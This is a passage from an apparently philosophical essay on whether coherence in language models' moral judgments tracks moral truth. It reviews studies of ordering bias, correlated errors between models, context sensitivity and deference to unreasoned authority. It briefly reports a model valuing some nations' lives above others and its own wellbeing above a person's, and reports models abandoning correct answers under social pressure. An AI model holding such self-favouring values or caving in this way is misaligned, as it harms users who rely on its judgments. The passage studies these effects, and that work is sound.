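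When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had clear and nearly identical rankings. They call this an artefact of averaging, partly because for three of the models the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. This may be a little harsh, since averaging over both orders is a good way to find a weak moral preference in a model with a strong tendency to pick the first option. But the model's answer to a single question is still affected by that tendency.

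The same issue affects the best-known evidence that models' values become more coherent as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle like the one with disloyalty, unfairness and cruelty. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A single scale of value also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

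Some of those values were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

This study measures preferences rather than moral beliefs, and the exchange rates come from a curve that the researchers fitted to many separate choices. Still, it shows that choices can fit a scale of value very well when the scale itself looks badly wrong. The researchers had to rely on their own moral views to notice the problem, because they could not have detected it from the structure of the preferences.

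Sensitivity to details is harder to classify as consistent or inconsistent. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Across 22 models, most of the average shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

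Deciding whether it is inconsistent to break a rule for your family but not for strangers requires a moral judgment, as it does in the cases of the organs and the flood. A system with a low sensitivity score could therefore have steady principles or be missing something important.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted most, by 12 points, when the scenarios were changed to involve family members, while most models responded more to changes in the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their answers in the same cases as people did. The researchers could also make a model more or less sensitive to these changes by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. If engineers can adjust steadiness directly, a model may be steady only because they adjusted it.

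*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with people's on 500 short moral questions from an existing benchmark. Three people answered each question. Three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave the majority's answer 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. But the models often gave different reasons from the people's. When people and models picked the principles that made an act wrong, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

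Machidon and colleagues use the majority answer only as a point of comparison and say explicitly that it isn't moral truth. A model's answer that differs from it may therefore be wrong, or may reflect something the people missed.

### Does agreement among models count?

The three models agreed with each other more than the people did, both in their answers (91% of the time) and in their reasons (an overlap of 0.69). But the figures imply that when one model departed from the majority answer, another did too about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if their departures had been unrelated. This weakens a realist's case for treating the models as independent witnesses whose agreement makes their verdicts more likely to be true.

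We can't tell from this whether the models share insights or mistakes, but we can on questions with known answers, where they share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them.

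Models from the same company had more errors in common, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The opinions of several of the best models are therefore less independent than someone consulting them might hope.

Later studies of other subjects found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

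*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that models from three developers made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose *n* judges are equally good, their errors average out to zero over many questions, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*. If we average their answers, the expected squared error, as a fraction of a single judge's, is

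$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

Averaging the judgments of three fully independent judges would reduce the squared error to 33% of a single judge's. With three human forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, it would fall to 47%. With three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, it would fall only to 85%, and adding more such models could not bring it below 77%.

AI systems may share errors because they were trained on the same text, or because some wrong answers are tempting and people fall for them too. The second explanation doesn't help the realist much, because a tempting moral mistake would also lead judges to agree when they were all wrong.

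The correlations may be higher or lower for moral questions, and nobody can measure them without knowing the right answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as models get larger. We would expect this if larger models were better at recognising moral facts, but also if they were all getting better at learning from much the same text, which is the explanation Mazeika and colleagues suggest.

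One model's verdicts are even less independent. Asking it the same question ten times shows how settled its answer is, but the ten answers are closer to copies of one witness's report than to reports from ten witnesses. Its verdicts on ten different cases can provide more evidence, but they all come from the same training. If that training made it undervalue animals, for example, its verdicts about hens, pigs and fish will probably all be wrong.

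### Can the realist restore the link?

A realist can reply that contradictions reveal definite errors, as they did with the chess engine, and this is the main advantage of testing for consistency. But only genuine contradictions do this, and many of the conflicts in the studies above depend on how the researchers interpreted an answer or which details they thought mattered.

Genuine contradictions are also a weak guide to accuracy. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each and contradicts itself on ten of them. In each contradiction, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so at least ten of its 200 answers are right and at least ten are wrong. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A system that never contradicts itself could be right about everything or nothing. We therefore can't determine which system is more accurate by counting contradictions,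 although developers can use each one to find a mistake.

She might reply that a capable system can test its moral views against far more facts and cases than any person could. This is her strongest reply when the source of error is carelessness. Suppose an accurate system passes each check 99% of the time, a careless one passes 95% of the time, and the checks are independent. Passing one check is almost no evidence of accuracy, but passing 100 in a row has a likelihood ratio of about 62:

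$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{100}\approx 62.$$

The same 100 checks cannot detect a system that applies a simple rule perfectly, because it passes them all. Passing all 100 is slight evidence that a system follows such a rule, since an accurate system would do so only 37% of the time.

Facts are more useful than extra cases for correcting an AI system's moral judgments, because the system has to supply the verdicts on those cases itself. Better information about hens could correct a system that condones cages on the assumption that hens don't mind them. But it won't help if the system gives no weight to the suffering of hens.

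There is also some evidence that models are worse at recognising good corrections to their moral judgments than to their factual ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers 40% of the time and right ones 32% of the time. On moral questions, where "right" means matching the benchmark, both figures were 37%. Models that knew more facts were better at resisting bad advice about facts, but not about morality.

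However, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time to begin with, which is no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, we wouldn't expect it to tell good advice from bad by the benchmark's standard. Leading models did far better in the study by Machidon and colleagues, which selected its questions from the same benchmark and compared the models with a new group of people. So the result may reflect these questions, or how the researchers presented them, more than moral judgment in general.

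Finally, the realist could try to restore independence by using moral judgments that the developers kept out of training. If a system learned from people's judgments about some cases, and its principles then predicted their judgments about quite different cases, this would be good evidence that it had learned something general instead of memorising answers. The new judgments would also test the system's principles, much as a person's intuitions about cases she hasn't yet considered test hers.

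A system that accurately predicts moral judgments kept out of its training may still be wrong about morality, just as a law clerk may be able to predict a judge's next ruling even if that ruling is unjust. The people who made those judgments were shaped by the same culture, history and evolved dispositions as the text that the system learned from. Keeping the judgments out of training stops the system from copying them, but it doesn't remove this common source. If those people are wrong about animals, a system that predicts their judgments well will be wrong in the same way.

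A more informative test would keep out a whole moral outlook. Researchers could train a system only on text from societies that accepted slavery, leaving out everything that argued against it. They could then have it remove contradictions from its moral views and see whether it came to condemn slavery. One success could be luck, but if similar systems also dropped other views that we now think terrible, the realist would have some evidence that becoming more consistent tends to move a system towards the truth. She would have to assume that slavery is wrong to score the result, but most realists are more confident of that than of any theory about coherence.
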